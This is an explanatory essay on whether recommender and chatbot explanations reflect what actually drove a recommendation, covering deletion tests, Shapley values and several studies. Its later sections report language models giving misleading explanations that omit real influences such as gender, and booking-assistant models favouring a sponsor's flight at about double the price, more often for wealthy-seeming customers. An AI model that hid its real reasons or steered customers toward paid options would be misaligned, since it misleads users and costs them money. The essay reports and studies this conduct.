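Suppose the customer who wants headphones bought a portable speaker last spring. An engineer can delete that purchase from the record the ranker uses when the customer asks her question, without changing the ranker. Or the engineer can delete it from the data the shop used to fit the ranker, and then refit the ranker.

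The first deletion shows what the chatbot would recommend today if the customer removed the speaker from her profile, and the second shows what it would recommend if she had never bought the speaker. The first is usually more useful to a customer who wants to change her recommendations.

In a simple collaborative filter, the two answers will nearly always agree. Removing one of the 200 speaker buyers in the earlier example, a customer who doesn't own the headphones, raises the similarity of the two products only from 0.40 to 40 / √(199 × 50), or 0.401. Her speaker purchase therefore affects her recommendation almost entirely by being in her own record.

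Deleting the stated reason from a customer's current data may not change the recommendation, even if the recommendation might have been different had the model never been trained on that data. Some rankers learn a list of numbers for each customer during training and use only that list afterwards. Deleting a product, such as a speaker, from the customer's visible profile then changes nothing until the shop retrains the ranker. Similarly, if the operator fine-tuned the language model on her old chats, deleting those chats from the prompt does not undo the training.

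Yao, Wang and Li (2022), in *Counterfactually Evaluating Explanations in Recommender Systems*, turned the retraining test into a score, which they call Counterfactual Proximity. They delete the items named in an explanation from the training data, retrain the recommender and calculate

highest score of any other item − score of the recommended item

If the best rival now scores 0.70 and the recommended item 0.62, the result is +0.08. A positive result means the item has lost first place. A negative result means it is still first, and the size of the number is its remaining lead. Because retraining takes a lot of computation, the researchers also tested a faster version that updates only the numbers for customers, not those for items.

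They then asked 400 people to imagine having watched nine films, and showed them a recommendation explained by three of the nine. Quality checks left 384 responses. People rated explanations with the highest Counterfactual Proximity 4.12 out of 5 for helping them understand why they got the recommendation, and those with the lowest 3.57. So people somewhat preferred explanations that had made a difference to the recommendation.

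People's judgments of transparency, meaning whether an explanation helped them understand how the system worked, correlated more strongly with shared genres (0.46) than with Counterfactual Proximity (0.37). Many wrote that matching genres made the recommendation easy to understand, but the recommender had learned only from ratings and had no data on genres.

### How many deletions it takes

Researchers call how well an explanation matches what the recommender responds to its "fidelity", and they usually measure it by deletion. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *From Top-1 to Top-K*, compared eleven explanation methods on six recommenders, with data on films (MovieLens), music (Yahoo) and fashion (Amazon). They kept each recommender fixed and deleted items only from its input, so their results concern the record the recommender reads when it makes a recommendation.

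Some methods give every item in the history an importance score. To test these scores, Nguyen and colleagues deleted a tenth of the history at a time, starting with the highest-scored items, and counted how often the recommended item was still in the top three. They then repeated the test starting with the lowest-scored items. On the film data, with the method LXR, the recommended item was still in the top three at 13% of the steps when the highest-scored films were deleted first and at 50% when the lowest-scored were deleted first, so LXR had evidently identified films that mattered. On the fashion data, where the average customer had only about five purchases, the figures for the method LIME-RS were 14.7% and 15.0%, so the purchases it scored as important mattered hardly more than those it scored as unimportant.

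Other methods name a set of items to delete, so one can check whether deleting them changes the recommendation. The table gives four results for the film data.

| Method | Type of recommender | Film leaves the top three | Average number of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACCENT | matrix factorisation | 18% | 1.0 |
| LXR | matrix factorisation | 81% | 11.2 |
| UNR-Explainer | graph-based | 19% | 1.2 |
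| C2Explainer | graph-based | 98% | about 222,000 |

Matrix factorisation gives each customer and product a list of numbers, while a graph-based recommender treats everybody's interactions as one network. An explanation of a graph-based recommendation may therefore involve what other people did. C2Explainer nearly always succeeded in changing the recommendation, but it changed some 222,000 of the 575,000 interactions in one dataset. No customer could use an explanation that depends on changing more than a third of what everyone watched.

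Methods that succeeded more often generally needed more changes, but not always. On the fashion data, UNR-Explainer removed the product from the top three in 58% of cases with about two changes, while another method needed 25 changes to reach 54%.

A sentence in a chat window has room for perhaps two to four past purchases. Barkan, Schein and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of that length in *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration*. Their method, SPINRec, did at least as well as its rivals in nearly every test, partly because it generates several candidate explanations and keeps the one with the best fidelity score. But after they deleted the four most influential films from the MovieLens histories, the recommended film was still in the top five for 64% to 91% of people, depending on the recommender. On the music data, the figure was 46% to 50%. First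 place is easier to lose than a place in the top five, so explanations from a chatbot that recommends one product would do somewhat better, but many short "because you bought these" explanations would still fail the test.

Success rates also depend heavily on what counts as success. Tran and colleagues found that ACCENT worked in 57% or 82% of cases, and Nguyen and colleagues put it at 18% on the film data. *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives* (Cahlik, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) reported 99% on the same film data with a different recommender. ACCENT deleted about one film on average in Nguyen and colleagues' test, while Cahlik and colleagues allowed up to 50 deletions and ACCENT made about ten. A shop that advertised explanations with "99% fidelity" would have to state how many deletions it allowed for readers to interpret the figure.

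### Why this one and not that one

Setting the ratings of both pairs of headphones to zero leaves A in first place. But if only A's rating were set to zero, B would win by 0.676 to 0.500. A would lose its lead if its rating fell below about 2.9 stars. The shop's owner could therefore argue that the 4.5 stars did matter.

A's ratings did matter, because a badly rated A would not have come first. But they don't explain why A beat B, which has 4.6 stars. Yu (2025) discusses the same problem in *Comparative Explanations via Counterfactual Reasoning in Recommendations*, using another invented example about headphones. The recommended pair scores 42 points and its closest rival scores 40. A small cut in the recommended pair's comfort score would put it second, so the usual method names comfort as the reason, even though the rival is more comfortable.

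Yu's solution is to swap the two products' values for one feature at a time and see whether the order reverses. In that example, only swapping the prices does so, which makes price the reason. Applied to A and B, the swap gives these scores:

| Swapped | Headphones A | Headphones B | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to history | 0.870 | 0.576 | A |
| Star ratings | 0.776 | 0.670 | A |
| Promotion | 0.570 | 0.876 | B |

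The promotion is again the only input that explains A's lead over B. On Amazon reviews of electronics, the features Yu's method identified were necessary for the recommendation in 73% of cases, compared with 51% for the earlier method that reduces values.

One can also test whether a recommendation would change without particular items in the customer's history. Varasteh, Bogina and colleagues (2026), in *Why This, Not That?*, trained a network to find the past items that put one recommendation above another. In their example, *Alien* ranks above *Braveheart* for a made-up viewer. Deleting *Halloween*, *Forbidden Planet* and *Brazil* from the viewer's history reverses the order, while *Apollo 13* and other films about space have much less influence.

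Most real explanations were longer than this. On the film data, their best method could reverse the order of two recommendations for 80% or 92% of people, depending on the recommender, but it needed more than 20 deletions on average, compared with seven to nine on the music data. Varasteh and colleagues point out that some reversals may be impossible. If a recommender has learned that almost everyone prefers *Barbie* to the Iranian art film *A Taste of Cherry*, there may be no realistic change to one person's history that would reverse their order. The true explanation would then be that *Barbie* is popular, and a sentence about the viewer's personal taste would be wrong.

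### From a list of deletions to a sentence

A list of ten films is hard to read, so Cahlik and colleagues use a language model to summarise it. They first use a method such as ACCENT to find the films whose deletion from the person's history pushes the recommendation out of the top five. They then give the language model the genres and release years of up to 20 of these films and, for contrast, up to 20 others from the history. They leave out the titles so that the model can't use information about the films from its training. The model writes a short phrase to follow "because you watched", such as "mystery and action films from 1970s to 1990s".

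Two scores measure how well the phrase fits the influential films. Correctness is the share of those films that match it. Informativeness is that share minus the share of the other films in the history that match it, so a phrase that matches both groups equally often scores about zero. Cahlik and colleagues also trained the language models to prefer phrases that scored well on such measures.

When the deletions came from ACCENT, the trained models scored between 0.40 and 0.49 for correctness, meaning that more than half of the influential films did not match the phrase meant to summarise them. The models scored around 0.2 for informativeness. One phrase, "comedy films from 1980s and 1990s", got full marks for language but matched 25% of the influential films and 45% of the others.

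The counterfactual test also applies to the original list, and its result may not hold for a summary. Cahlik and colleagues did not test the phrase itself, which would require deleting every comedy from the 1980s and 1990s and running the recommender again. The recommender they used learns from who watched what. "Comedy" is the language model's description of the films, much like the spy theme in the *Bourne Identity* example.

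Still, this is a better starting point than asking a language model to explain a recommendation from the product description alone. The model at least receives films that affected the result, and a shop could discard any phrase that fails the deletion test.

### Two purchases, either of which is enough

Suppose the customer already owns two almost identical pairs of noise-cancelling headphones. The ranker measures similarity by the closest past purchase only, and it recommends a new pair with a similarity of 0.80 over an otherwise equal rival with 0.60. If she deletes either of her past purchases, the other keeps the similarity at 0.80. Neither purchase makes a difference when removed alone, even though the recommendation plainly came from them.

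The definition can handle this case because it requires a smallest *set*. If deleting both purchases lowers the similarity to 0.30, the rival is recommended instead, and the two purchases together are the counterfactual explanation. But ACCENT would not find them, because it ranks items by their separate effects, which are zero here, and would stop before trying the pair. Testing every pair would find them, and a history of 100 purchases has only 4,950 pairs. For larger groups of substitutes, there are soon too many combinations to test this way.

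Real histories seem to contain many such substitutes. In one of Barkan and colleagues' tests on film data, the recommended film kept 94% of its score when they deleted the four most influential films from the history, and 88% when they kept only those four.

Checking whether the stated reason is sufficient, meaning that it would produce the recommendation by itself, is too easy a test to use alone. Yu included a crude method that names the features a customer writes about most. On the electronics data, those features were sufficient for the recommendation in 78% of cases but necessary in only 10%. A chatbot that repeated back the features customers mention most would therefore look faithful if it were tested only for sufficiency.

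A better rule is to accept a purchase as a reason if it belongs to at least one smallest set whose removal changes the recommendation. Both of the customer's old headphone purchases qualify. In the case of A and B, the history and star ratings do not, because the only smallest set is the promotion bonus. They also fail the sufficiency test, since B wins whether they are used separately or together.

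### Several true explanations

That result treats the history as a single input, and it can change if each purchase is treated separately. Suppose a travel case the customer once bought accounts for 0.20 of A's similarity to her history and none of B's. Without it, A's similarity falls to 0.40 and its score to 0.670, just below B's 0.676. The travel case and the promotion are now each a counterfactual explanation with one element.

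The chatbot still recommends A when the customer's whole history is deleted, but it recommends B when only the travel case purchase is deleted, because the rest of her history favours B. It could truthfully tell her, "If you hadn't bought the travel case, I would have recommended B", and leave out the promotion. A search restricted to her history would produce exactly this answer.

Hasami and Mansoury use the term "Rashomon effect" for cases where several explanations are valid, and they suggest choosing the one that best fits the person's tastes. In their experiment, a language model described each person's tastes, and the software dropped the films that fitted the description least before ACCENT began its search. On the film data, the films in the explanations were then somewhat closer in popularity to those people usually chose, but the share of cases without any explanation rose from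 15% to 21%.

Filtering explanations for typical purchases makes them easier to accept but somewhat less useful. A customer whose brother bought gaming headsets through her account needs to hear about the purchases that don't fit her, and the filter would remove those first. If several explanations are valid, the shop should at least search all the inputs, including its own promotions, and not choose an explanation by how good it sounds.

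### Customers who could not exist

Deleting inputs can produce a customer record unlike any the recommender has processed, such as one with no history at all or one with five lenses but no camera. A neural network may respond to such a record in ways that reveal little about how it handles real customers. This problem doesn't arise in the headphones example, because the shop's formula applies the same weights to everyone, but it does affect most rankers that learn from data.

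Černý and colleagues respond by looking for changes that are both small and plausible, meaning likely given the records of real customers. For someone who gave *Pulp Fiction* four stars, "you would not have got *Kill Bill* if you had given *Pulp Fiction* three" is more plausible than the same sentence with one star. On data from the review site Yelp, the smallest successful change involved 1.7 interactions on average, but taking plausibility into account raised this to 2.7.

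It is unclear whether customers notice the benefit. Černý and colleagues showed 20 people several versions of explanations that used their own bank transactions to explain which shops' cashback offers they might like. The version with the highest average rating ignored plausibility and gave the shortest explanations, about three shops each. It also required only that the recommended shop's score fall, which doesn't guarantee a lower rank because rivals' scores may fall too. In tests on public data, about 30% of such explanations left the item on the recommended list. Twenty people are too few to settle the matter, but a shop that chose explanations by customer ratings could end up with false ones.

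For a chatbot, the simplest precaution is to make small deletions from a customer's record rather than large ones. A record with one purchase missing usually still resembles a real customer's. Testing the chatbot on it also shows whether the recommendation would change without that purchase, which is what the customer is most likely to ask.

### A different answer on every run

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a chatbot may recommend A on one run and B on the next even though nothing has changed. If B appears after an engineer deletes a line from the prompt, the deletion may not be the cause. Tran and colleagues had a milder form of this problem when they retrained their recommenders, and they switched off one source of randomness in the training to reduce it.

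The remedy is to run each version of the prompt many times and compare how often the chatbot recommends A. Suppose it recommends A in 80 of 100 runs when the prompt includes the customer's remark about trains, and in 50 of 100 when it doesn't. The difference is 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13. If each version were run only ten times, and A appeared eight times with the remark and five times without it, the margin would be about 40 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

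If the chatbot tells her "I recommended A because you mentioned the train", it suggests that without that remark she would have seen something else, but A would have come up half the time anyway. The tests support a weaker explanation, such as "your remark about the train made this pair more likely".

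## How much each past preference or rating counted

Removing an input and rerunning the chatbot shows whether that input made a difference. Many explanations also imply how much an input mattered. "Mainly because of your past purchases" implies that the purchases counted more than anything else, and even a plain list of two reasons suggests that these were the important ones. Checking such a claim requires working out how much each input contributed to the recommendation.

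The usual tool for this is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide what a group achieves together among its members. Silva illustrates it with three children who pool their money for ice cream. Ana has $6, Bruno has $4 and Charles has $3. A tub costs $7 for 500 grams, $9 for 750 grams and $11 for 1,000 grams. None of them can afford a tub alone, but together they can buy 1,000 grams.

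To find Ana's fair share, imagine the children arriving at the shop one at a time, and credit each child with the ice cream their arrival adds. If Ana comes first, she adds nothing. If she comes second, she adds 750 grams, whichever child is already there. If she comes last, she adds 500 grams, because the other two could already buy the smallest tub. There are six possible orders, and she has each position in two of them, so her average is

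(0 + 0 + 750 + 750 + 500 + 500) / 6 ≈ 417 grams

Bruno and Charles get about 292 grams each.

For a recommendation, the inputs take the place of the children. Write v(S) for the outcome when the system has only the inputs in the set S, and n for the total number of inputs. The Shapley value of input i is then

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second is what i adds at that point.

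Shapley values are the only way of dividing the credit that meets four conditions:

- The shares add up to the whole difference between having all the inputs and having none.
- Two inputs that always add the same amount get the same share.
- An input that never adds anything gets zero.
- If an outcome is the sum of two others, each input's share is the sum of its shares in those two.

A purchase that the ranker doesn't use gets no credit. If either of two near-identical purchases would have been enough to produce the recommendation, each gets a credit of 0.5.

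### Four questions about the same headphones

These guarantees hold for any outcome v, but the shares depend on the outcome being divided. The shop's formula only adds its terms, so an input contributes the same amount to a score whatever order the inputs are added in, and the Shapley values can be read directly from the formula. The table gives them for four questions about headphones A. For the second question, suppose the shop's average pair has a similarity of 0.40 and 4.4 stars, and the shop promotes one pair in ten.

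| Question | History | Ratings | Promotion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What makes up A's score? | 0.300 | 0.270 | 0.200 | 0.770 |
| Why does A score more than the average pair? | 0.100 | 0.006 | 0.180 | 0.286 |
| Why does A score more than B? | −0.100 | −0.006 | 0.200 | 0.094 |
| Why did A win? | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, v is 1 if A comes first with the given inputs and 0 otherwise, including ties. A comes first exactly when the promotion is among the inputs, so the promotion gets all the credit.

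A chatbot could therefore truthfully say that the customer's history contributed more to A's score than anything else did, even though that history reduced A's lead over B. A shop that reports "shares of influence" has to state what they are shares of. Otherwise, it can choose whichever row makes its recommendation look best.

### What exact values cost

An exact calculation requires a run for every possible subset of the inputs, or 2^n runs for n inputs. Six past purchases need 64 runs, and twenty need 1,048,576. If a language model makes the recommendation and each request costs one cent, the exact values for a customer with twenty purchases would cost more than $10,000.

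Most researchers therefore use approximations, usually a family of methods called SHAP that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. Standard SHAP tries only a sample of the subsets, so its results may differ from the exact Shapley values. In one test on recommenders, Barkan and colleagues deleted the four past items that each method ranked as most influential. The recommended item stayed in the top five in 75% of cases when SHAP chose the four, but in only 59% when they were chosen by similarity to the recommended item, and in 50% when a variant of SHAP designed for neural networks chose them. Sampling may not be the only reason standard SHAP did worse, because Shapley values average over histories of every length, whereas this test starts from the full history.

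Treating each group of inputs as a single player takes less computation. *FairFRESH* (2026) does this for a system that recommends food to households, dividing the credit among the system's components. On 500 households, the average values added up to 0.616. The "pantry" component accounted for 0.246 of this and the members' tastes for only 0.121, so "because you like it" would have explained about a fifth of the total. A component's Shapley value correlated well (0.76) with the loss from removing it, but some agreement was likely because the test removed components in the same way as the Shapley calculation. A shop with three groups of inputs (history, ratings and promotion) would need only eight runs, but it would not learn which purchase mattered.

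### Six preferences and a recommendation

Silva tested whether language models cite the preferences that influenced their recommendations, limiting the inputs to six so that exact values were practical to compute. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and Gemma 2 9B. For films, each model received three liked and three disliked titles from each of the 94 people in Silva's earlier study. For books, it received the same number from each of 100 readers, and for songs, the title and first five tracks of each of 100 Spotify playlists.

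Each model named two items that would suit the person or playlist and two that wouldn't, and explained each choice in response to a separate request. Silva then repeated the recommendation request with every subset of the six inputs. The outcome v was 1 if the model still recommended the item and 0 if it didn't.

Silva counted a preference as important if its Shapley value was above 0.1, and as cited if its title appeared in the explanation. Precision is the share of cited preferences that were important, and recall is the share of important preferences that the explanation cited. The F1 score combines them:

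F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It is 1 if the two sets match exactly and falls towards 0 if either measure is poor. These are the F1 scores for positive recommendations:

| Model | Films | Songs | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.744 | 0.661 | 0.226 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.712 | 0.632 | 0.233 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.641 | 0.659 | 0.355 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.677 | 0.468 | 0.170 |

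For films, GPT-4o's explanations cited 77% of the important preferences on average, and 72% of what they cited was important. For books, the figures were 19% and 28%. With every model, explanations of why an item would *not* suit someone scored lower for films and songs but higher for books.

Silva suggests that the models may know less about books. Another possible cause is popularity. If a model recommends the same bestseller regardless of the titles it receives, the reader's preferences have no influence, and an explanation that cites one of them is wrong even if that preference fits the book.

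### *The Godfather* and *Terminator 2*

One of Silva's examples shows what lies behind such scores. Mixtral recommended *The Godfather* to someone and explained that they might enjoy it because they liked action-packed films such as *Terminator 2* and *Charlie's Angels*. It added that *The Godfather* is not a horror film, which fitted their dislike of *Scary Movie*, *Scream* and *Friday the 13th*. The exact Shapley values were as follows:

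| Film | Person's opinion | Shapley value | Cited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Thelma & Louise* | liked | 0.450 | no |
| *Scary Movie* | disliked | 0.433 | yes |
| *Scream* | disliked | 0.383 | yes |
| *Friday the 13th* | disliked | 0.133 | yes |
| *Charlie's Angels* | liked | −0.150 | yes |
| *Terminator 2* | liked | −0.250 | yes |

A negative value means that, on average, adding the film to the list made Mixtral less likely to recommend *The Godfather*. The explanation was right about the horror films, but it got the influence of the action films backwards and left out the film that had the most influence.

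Four of the six preferences were important. The explanation cited five preferences, including three of the important ones, so its precision is 3/5 = 0.6 and its recall is 3/4 = 0.75. These respectable scores do not reflect the reversal, because citing a film with a value of −0.250 lowers them no more than citing one with a value of zero.

Silva's other measure, weighted coverage, does take the values into account. GPT-4o read each explanation and ranked the six preferences by the importance the explanation gave them. Silva then added the Shapley value of the top preference, half that of the next and a third of that of the one after. For *The Godfather*, the result is

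−0.250 + (−0.150 / 2) + (0.433 / 3) ≈ −0.181

Silva considers an explanation unfaithful if it scores below 0.5. For books, at least three quarters of each model's explanations scored below that. Mixtral, which Silva ranks second on F1, had the lowest typical scores on weighted coverage, so its explanations often cited relevant preferences but stressed the wrong ones.

### How far to trust the scores

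Silva chose the 0.5 cutoff after looking at the results, and the 0.1 cutoff is also a matter of judgment. Small changes to them can greatly change an explanation's score. In another example, Llama 3 explained why a reader of technical non-fiction wouldn't enjoy *The Devil Wears Prada*. One book in the reader's list had a Shapley value of 0.717, and two others had exactly 0.100, just short of counting as important. The explanation's precision was 0.25, but it would have been 0.75 if the rule had been "at least 0.1" instead of "above 0.1".

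A more serious problem is that Silva presents 0.5 as a necessary condition for faithfulness, but a faithful explanation can score lower when influence is spread out. If all six preferences contribute equally, each has a value of 1/6, and even a perfect explanation gets a weighted coverage of only 1/6 + 1/12 + 1/18, or about 0.31. Dividing each score by the best possible score for that recommendation would fix this.

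An F1 of 0.744 for films doesn't show that GPT-4o's explanations picked out what mattered, because an explanation that lists every film can score higher. For *The Godfather*, listing all six films would have given a precision of 0.67, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.80, while the actual explanation had an F1 of 0.67.

Citing a title is also different from giving it weight, and GPT-4o's ranking only partly solves this. In both of Silva's printed examples, GPT-4o ranks the titles in the order the explanation mentions them, but a writer may well put the main reason last.

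Another objection is that Silva, to save money, had the models write their explanations in a separate request. The defence is that the earlier study found no difference between asking for the recommendation and explanation together and asking separately. But that study measured what people thought of the explanations, so it doesn't show whether they were equally faithful. Still, the separate request resembles the arrangement in many shops, where one component chooses the product and another explains the choice.

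These objections make the averages less informative, especially for comparing models. The explanation for recommending *The Godfather* is still wrong at any threshold, because it presents *Terminator 2* as a reason for the recommendation when that film counted against it.

A good score would not prove much either, as Silva acknowledges. The test checks which titles influenced the model, but not which features of those titles did. For example, an explanation could correctly cite *Thelma & Louise* and add that the person likes road movies, when the model was actually influenced by the film's crime story.

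### From titles to concepts

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) tests explanations at the level of concepts, such as a person's age or skills. A helper language model lists the concepts in a question and rewrites the question with one of them changed or removed. The model under test answers each version many times. The faithfulness score is the correlation between how much each concept changes the answers and how often the explanations mention it.

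In the paper's opening example, GPT-3.5 had to decide whether candidate A, a 54-year-old man, or candidate B, a 26-year-old woman, was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose B in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose A in 70%. Its explanations mentioned traits or skills in over 80% of trials and age in well over half, but never gender.

To measure the effect of a concept, Matton and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the change makes no difference to the answers and grows as they move apart. For this swap it is

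0.70 × ln(0.70 / 0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30 / 0.74) ≈ 0.42

So gender had a large effect, but the explanations never mentioned it. The stated reasons also changed to fit the new answer. One explanation for choosing B cited her problem-solving skills, while one for choosing A after the swap cited her age and experience.

In the main experiments, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave misleading explanations of which evidence had influenced their answers to medical questions. On questions about social bias, their explanations hid the influence of safety measures.

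A shop could use the same method by changing "headphones for the train" to "headphones for the gym". If the chatbot recommends A equally often in both cases, but its explanations nearly always mention the train when the customer does, the train is a poor explanation. The shop should check individual concepts as well as the correlation, because a correlation ignores scale. If three concepts had effects of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and the explanations mentioned them in 1%, 2% and 4% of cases, the correlation would be 1 even though nearly every explanation left out all three.

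### Putting the numbers into words

If a language model can't be relied on to find the important inputs, the shop can calculate them and have the model write only the explanation. *FIRE* (Sani, Meskin and colleagues, 2025) describes a recommender that works this way. GPT-4.1-mini extracts customers' needs and products' features from reviews. XGBoost, a program that combines many decision trees, uses these needs and features to predict whether a person will like an item. SHAP then identifies the inputs that most influenced the prediction, and GPT-4.1-mini turns up to five of them into an explanation of 20 to 30 words.

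This design gives the writer the right information, which a model trained to imitate reviews lacks. But the tests that Sani and colleagues ran don't show that the sentences reflect that information accurately. They checked that the tone matched the predicted rating, that each sentence linked a need to a feature, and that the needs and features matched those in the review the customer later wrote. None of these checks compares the sentences with the SHAP values. Comparing them with reviews is an odd choice, since Sani and colleagues themselves argue that reviews don't reveal a recommender's reasoning.

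The requirement to link a need with a feature can make an explanation less faithful. Sometimes all the influential inputs concern the product rather than the customer. A faithful sentence would then mention no need, but Sani and colleagues count such sentences as failures.

FIRE also selects inputs by the size of their influence, regardless of whether they raised or lowered the prediction, so the writer could present a drawback as an advantage. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) documents errors of this kind in newer language models that turned SHAP values into prose. Every model stated at least 90% of the input values correctly on every dataset, but the models got the direction of influence wrong more often. In data on German loan applicants, having no checking account counted in an applicant's favour. This and two other favourable facts that sound unfavourable accounted for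 43% of the errors about direction. In data on students, two Mistral models described favourable facts as risks when explaining an unfavourable prediction.

A language model could easily make the same mistake with the headphones. If it is told that the shop recommended A and that the customer's history counted −0.10 towards A's lead, it could write that her history favours A, when her history counted against A.

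Software can catch such errors. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), one language model extracts the rank, direction and value of each input from a finished text, and the system compares them with the SHAP table and returns any mismatches for correction. The check seems worthwhile, because *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reports that a system for explaining credit decisions failed even a minimal check of this sort, although it was built along the lines the research literature recommends.

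In *Beyond Ranking Accuracy* (2026), Cao, Dombe and colleagues at Walmart tested what happens when the language model writing the explanation does not receive the attributions. The rankers in their study predict which groceries a customer will buy again. The researchers gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro the same 28 facts as the rankers, such as how often the customer buys an item, but not the rankers' scores, and asked each model to cite the three most important. They then replaced the cited facts with typical values and measured how much worse the rankers performed.

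On a private retail dataset, customers went on to buy 49% of the items an XGBoost ranker placed in its top three. Hiding the three facts SHAP selected for each item cut this share by 12 percentage points, compared with 4 points for the facts GPT-4o selected and 2.5 for three random facts. When the prompt also showed how each value compared with others, hiding GPT-4o's selections cut the share by 14 points, about as much as hiding SHAP's. This improvement did not carry over reliably to two public datasets, and on one of them hiding GPT-4o's selections often had no more effect than hiding random facts. Each dataset had only 100 customers, so small differences are weak evidence.

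In 3,599 explanations, 99.6% of the numbers matched the data, and the text rarely introduced a type of reason the model hadn't cited. A shop that checked its chatbot's sentences only against the customer's data would therefore find almost no errors, even though the choice of reasons could be little better than chance.

### Asking newer models what counted

Asking the model for the weights would take much less computation than running it 64 times. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) tried this on a task that shops also face, deciding whether two records describe the same product. Three language models scored how much each part of the records influenced their decisions. The scores were often unstable and only weakly related to what changed the decision. Methods that altered the records and reran the model were more reliable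 but took far more computation. Using the models' own scores to decide which alterations to try first gave comparable quality with as little as a tenth of the computation.

However, models can have some access to the weights behind their choices. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) fine-tuned two models to make choices using hidden, randomly drawn weights, such as how much one attribute of a product should count against another, and then asked the models to state those weights. Their answers correlated with the weights they were using at 0.54 and 0.50, and they could not have guessed random weights from common sense. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that the fine-tuning may have taught the models a fact about their preferences, which they then recalled without observing any decision. Either way, a correlation of about 0.5 is too weak for a shop to support a statement such as "mainly because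 of the price".

Results from old models may not carry over to new ones, and the evidence is mixed on whether explanations become more faithful as models improve. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were much better at naming changes to an input that would change their answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations help predict their answers to similar questions, but found no clear improvement with size among commercial models.

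*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of recent models. Eleven leading models, including GPT-5.5, answered general-knowledge questions that came with a user's suggested answer, and ended by stating what they had relied on. Zhou and colleagues also asked each question four times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with the suggestion present and in at most one of the four runs without it.

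Nine of the eleven models acknowledged an influential suggestion in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 55%, but it also credited 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference. Its average accuracy across the two kinds of case was (0.55 + 0.77) / 2 = 0.66, the best of the eleven, while guessing would give 0.50. Judging the influence of one suggested quiz answer is simpler than weighing fifty past purchases, so the same models seem unlikely to do better with a purchase history.

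*Reasoning with Evidence, Not Merely Rationales* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that states its reasons before it recommends anything, instead of afterwards. Suppose, as in the paper's example, that a customer has praised a pair of headphones as very comfortable and complained about the battery of some earbuds. A language model first writes short claims, such as "prefers comfort", each linked to a past review. It then recommends a product using only the claims and the linked reviews, so the rest of the history can't influence the choice directly.

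During training, Hou and colleagues check both steps. They hide the review about comfort and check whether this lowers the claim's likelihood more than hiding a comparable review that the claim doesn't cite. They also delete the claim and measure how much the recommended product's lead over its strongest rival shrinks. This deletion test can fail a true claim if another claim makes the same point, as with the customer's two near-identical pairs of headphones. Even with the restriction, their system recommended slightly more accurately than its competitors on all three datasets.

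## Reasons left out: sponsorship, price and guesses about the customer

A chat reply has room for two or three reasons, but a recommendation usually depends on many more. Even if a shop knows exactly how much each input counted, its chatbot has to leave most of them out. This is usually harmless, but a true explanation can still mislead the customer, because she also draws conclusions from what it doesn't mention.

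The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of how a speaker can mislead without lying, and *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to chatbots that earn money from advertising. According to Grice, people who converse cooperatively follow four maxims. They say only what they have grounds to believe (quality), give as much information as the listener needs (quantity), keep to the point (relevance), and are brief and clear (manner). Listeners rely on this, so when a friend recommends a restaurant because the fish is fresh, they assume the friend has nothing more important to add. If the friend owns the restaurant and doesn't mention it, the friend has broken the maxim of quantity, even though the recommendation contains no lie.

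To be complete in this sense, an explanation needs to mention only the influences that meet two conditions. The influence must have changed the recommendation or made it clearly more likely, and a reasonable customer who learned of it would draw a different conclusion from the stated reasons. The table applies both conditions to invented examples of omissions.

| Influence left out | Changed the recommendation? | Would change her conclusion? | Fair to leave out? |
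|---|---|---|---|
| The exact weight of the star rating | no | no | yes |
| A closer match was out of stock | yes | rarely, since shops sell what they have | usually |
| The maker's payment moved the product from second place to first | yes | yes | no |
| The model guessed from her job that she could pay more | yes | yes | no |

A faithful explanation has to mention sponsorship even if everyone knows that shops want to make money. A customer who knows that some recommendations are paid for still doesn't know which ones, and she can't allow for sponsorship without knowing that.

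In a harder case, a maker pays for promotion, but its headphones would have come first anyway. The payment doesn't explain the recommendation, so the explanation is complete without it. But the customer can't check that the payment made no difference, and the shop has an obvious interest in telling her that it didn't. This is a good argument for disclosing every payment, whether or not it belongs in the explanation.

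### A flight at twice the price

Wu and colleagues had 23 language models act as booking assistants on a flight website. The system prompt named airlines that paid the site a commission and suggested, but did not require, that the assistant give them priority. When a customer asked for a flight, the model had to choose between a sponsor's flight and a similar one from another airline at roughly half the price. The software drew the sponsors at random in each trial, so a tendency to favour a particular airline could not explain the results. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer.

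Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsor's flight more than half the time. On average, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 28%. Their makers have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

The rates also depended on how rich the customer seemed from details in their messages, such as an occupation. On average, the models recommended the sponsor's flight to 64% of apparently wealthy customers and 49% of apparently poor ones. The gap was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 2 for Claude Opus 4.5. When the models reasoned before answering, the rate rose by about 17 points for wealthy customers and fell by about 9 for poor ones, though the fall could be due to chance.

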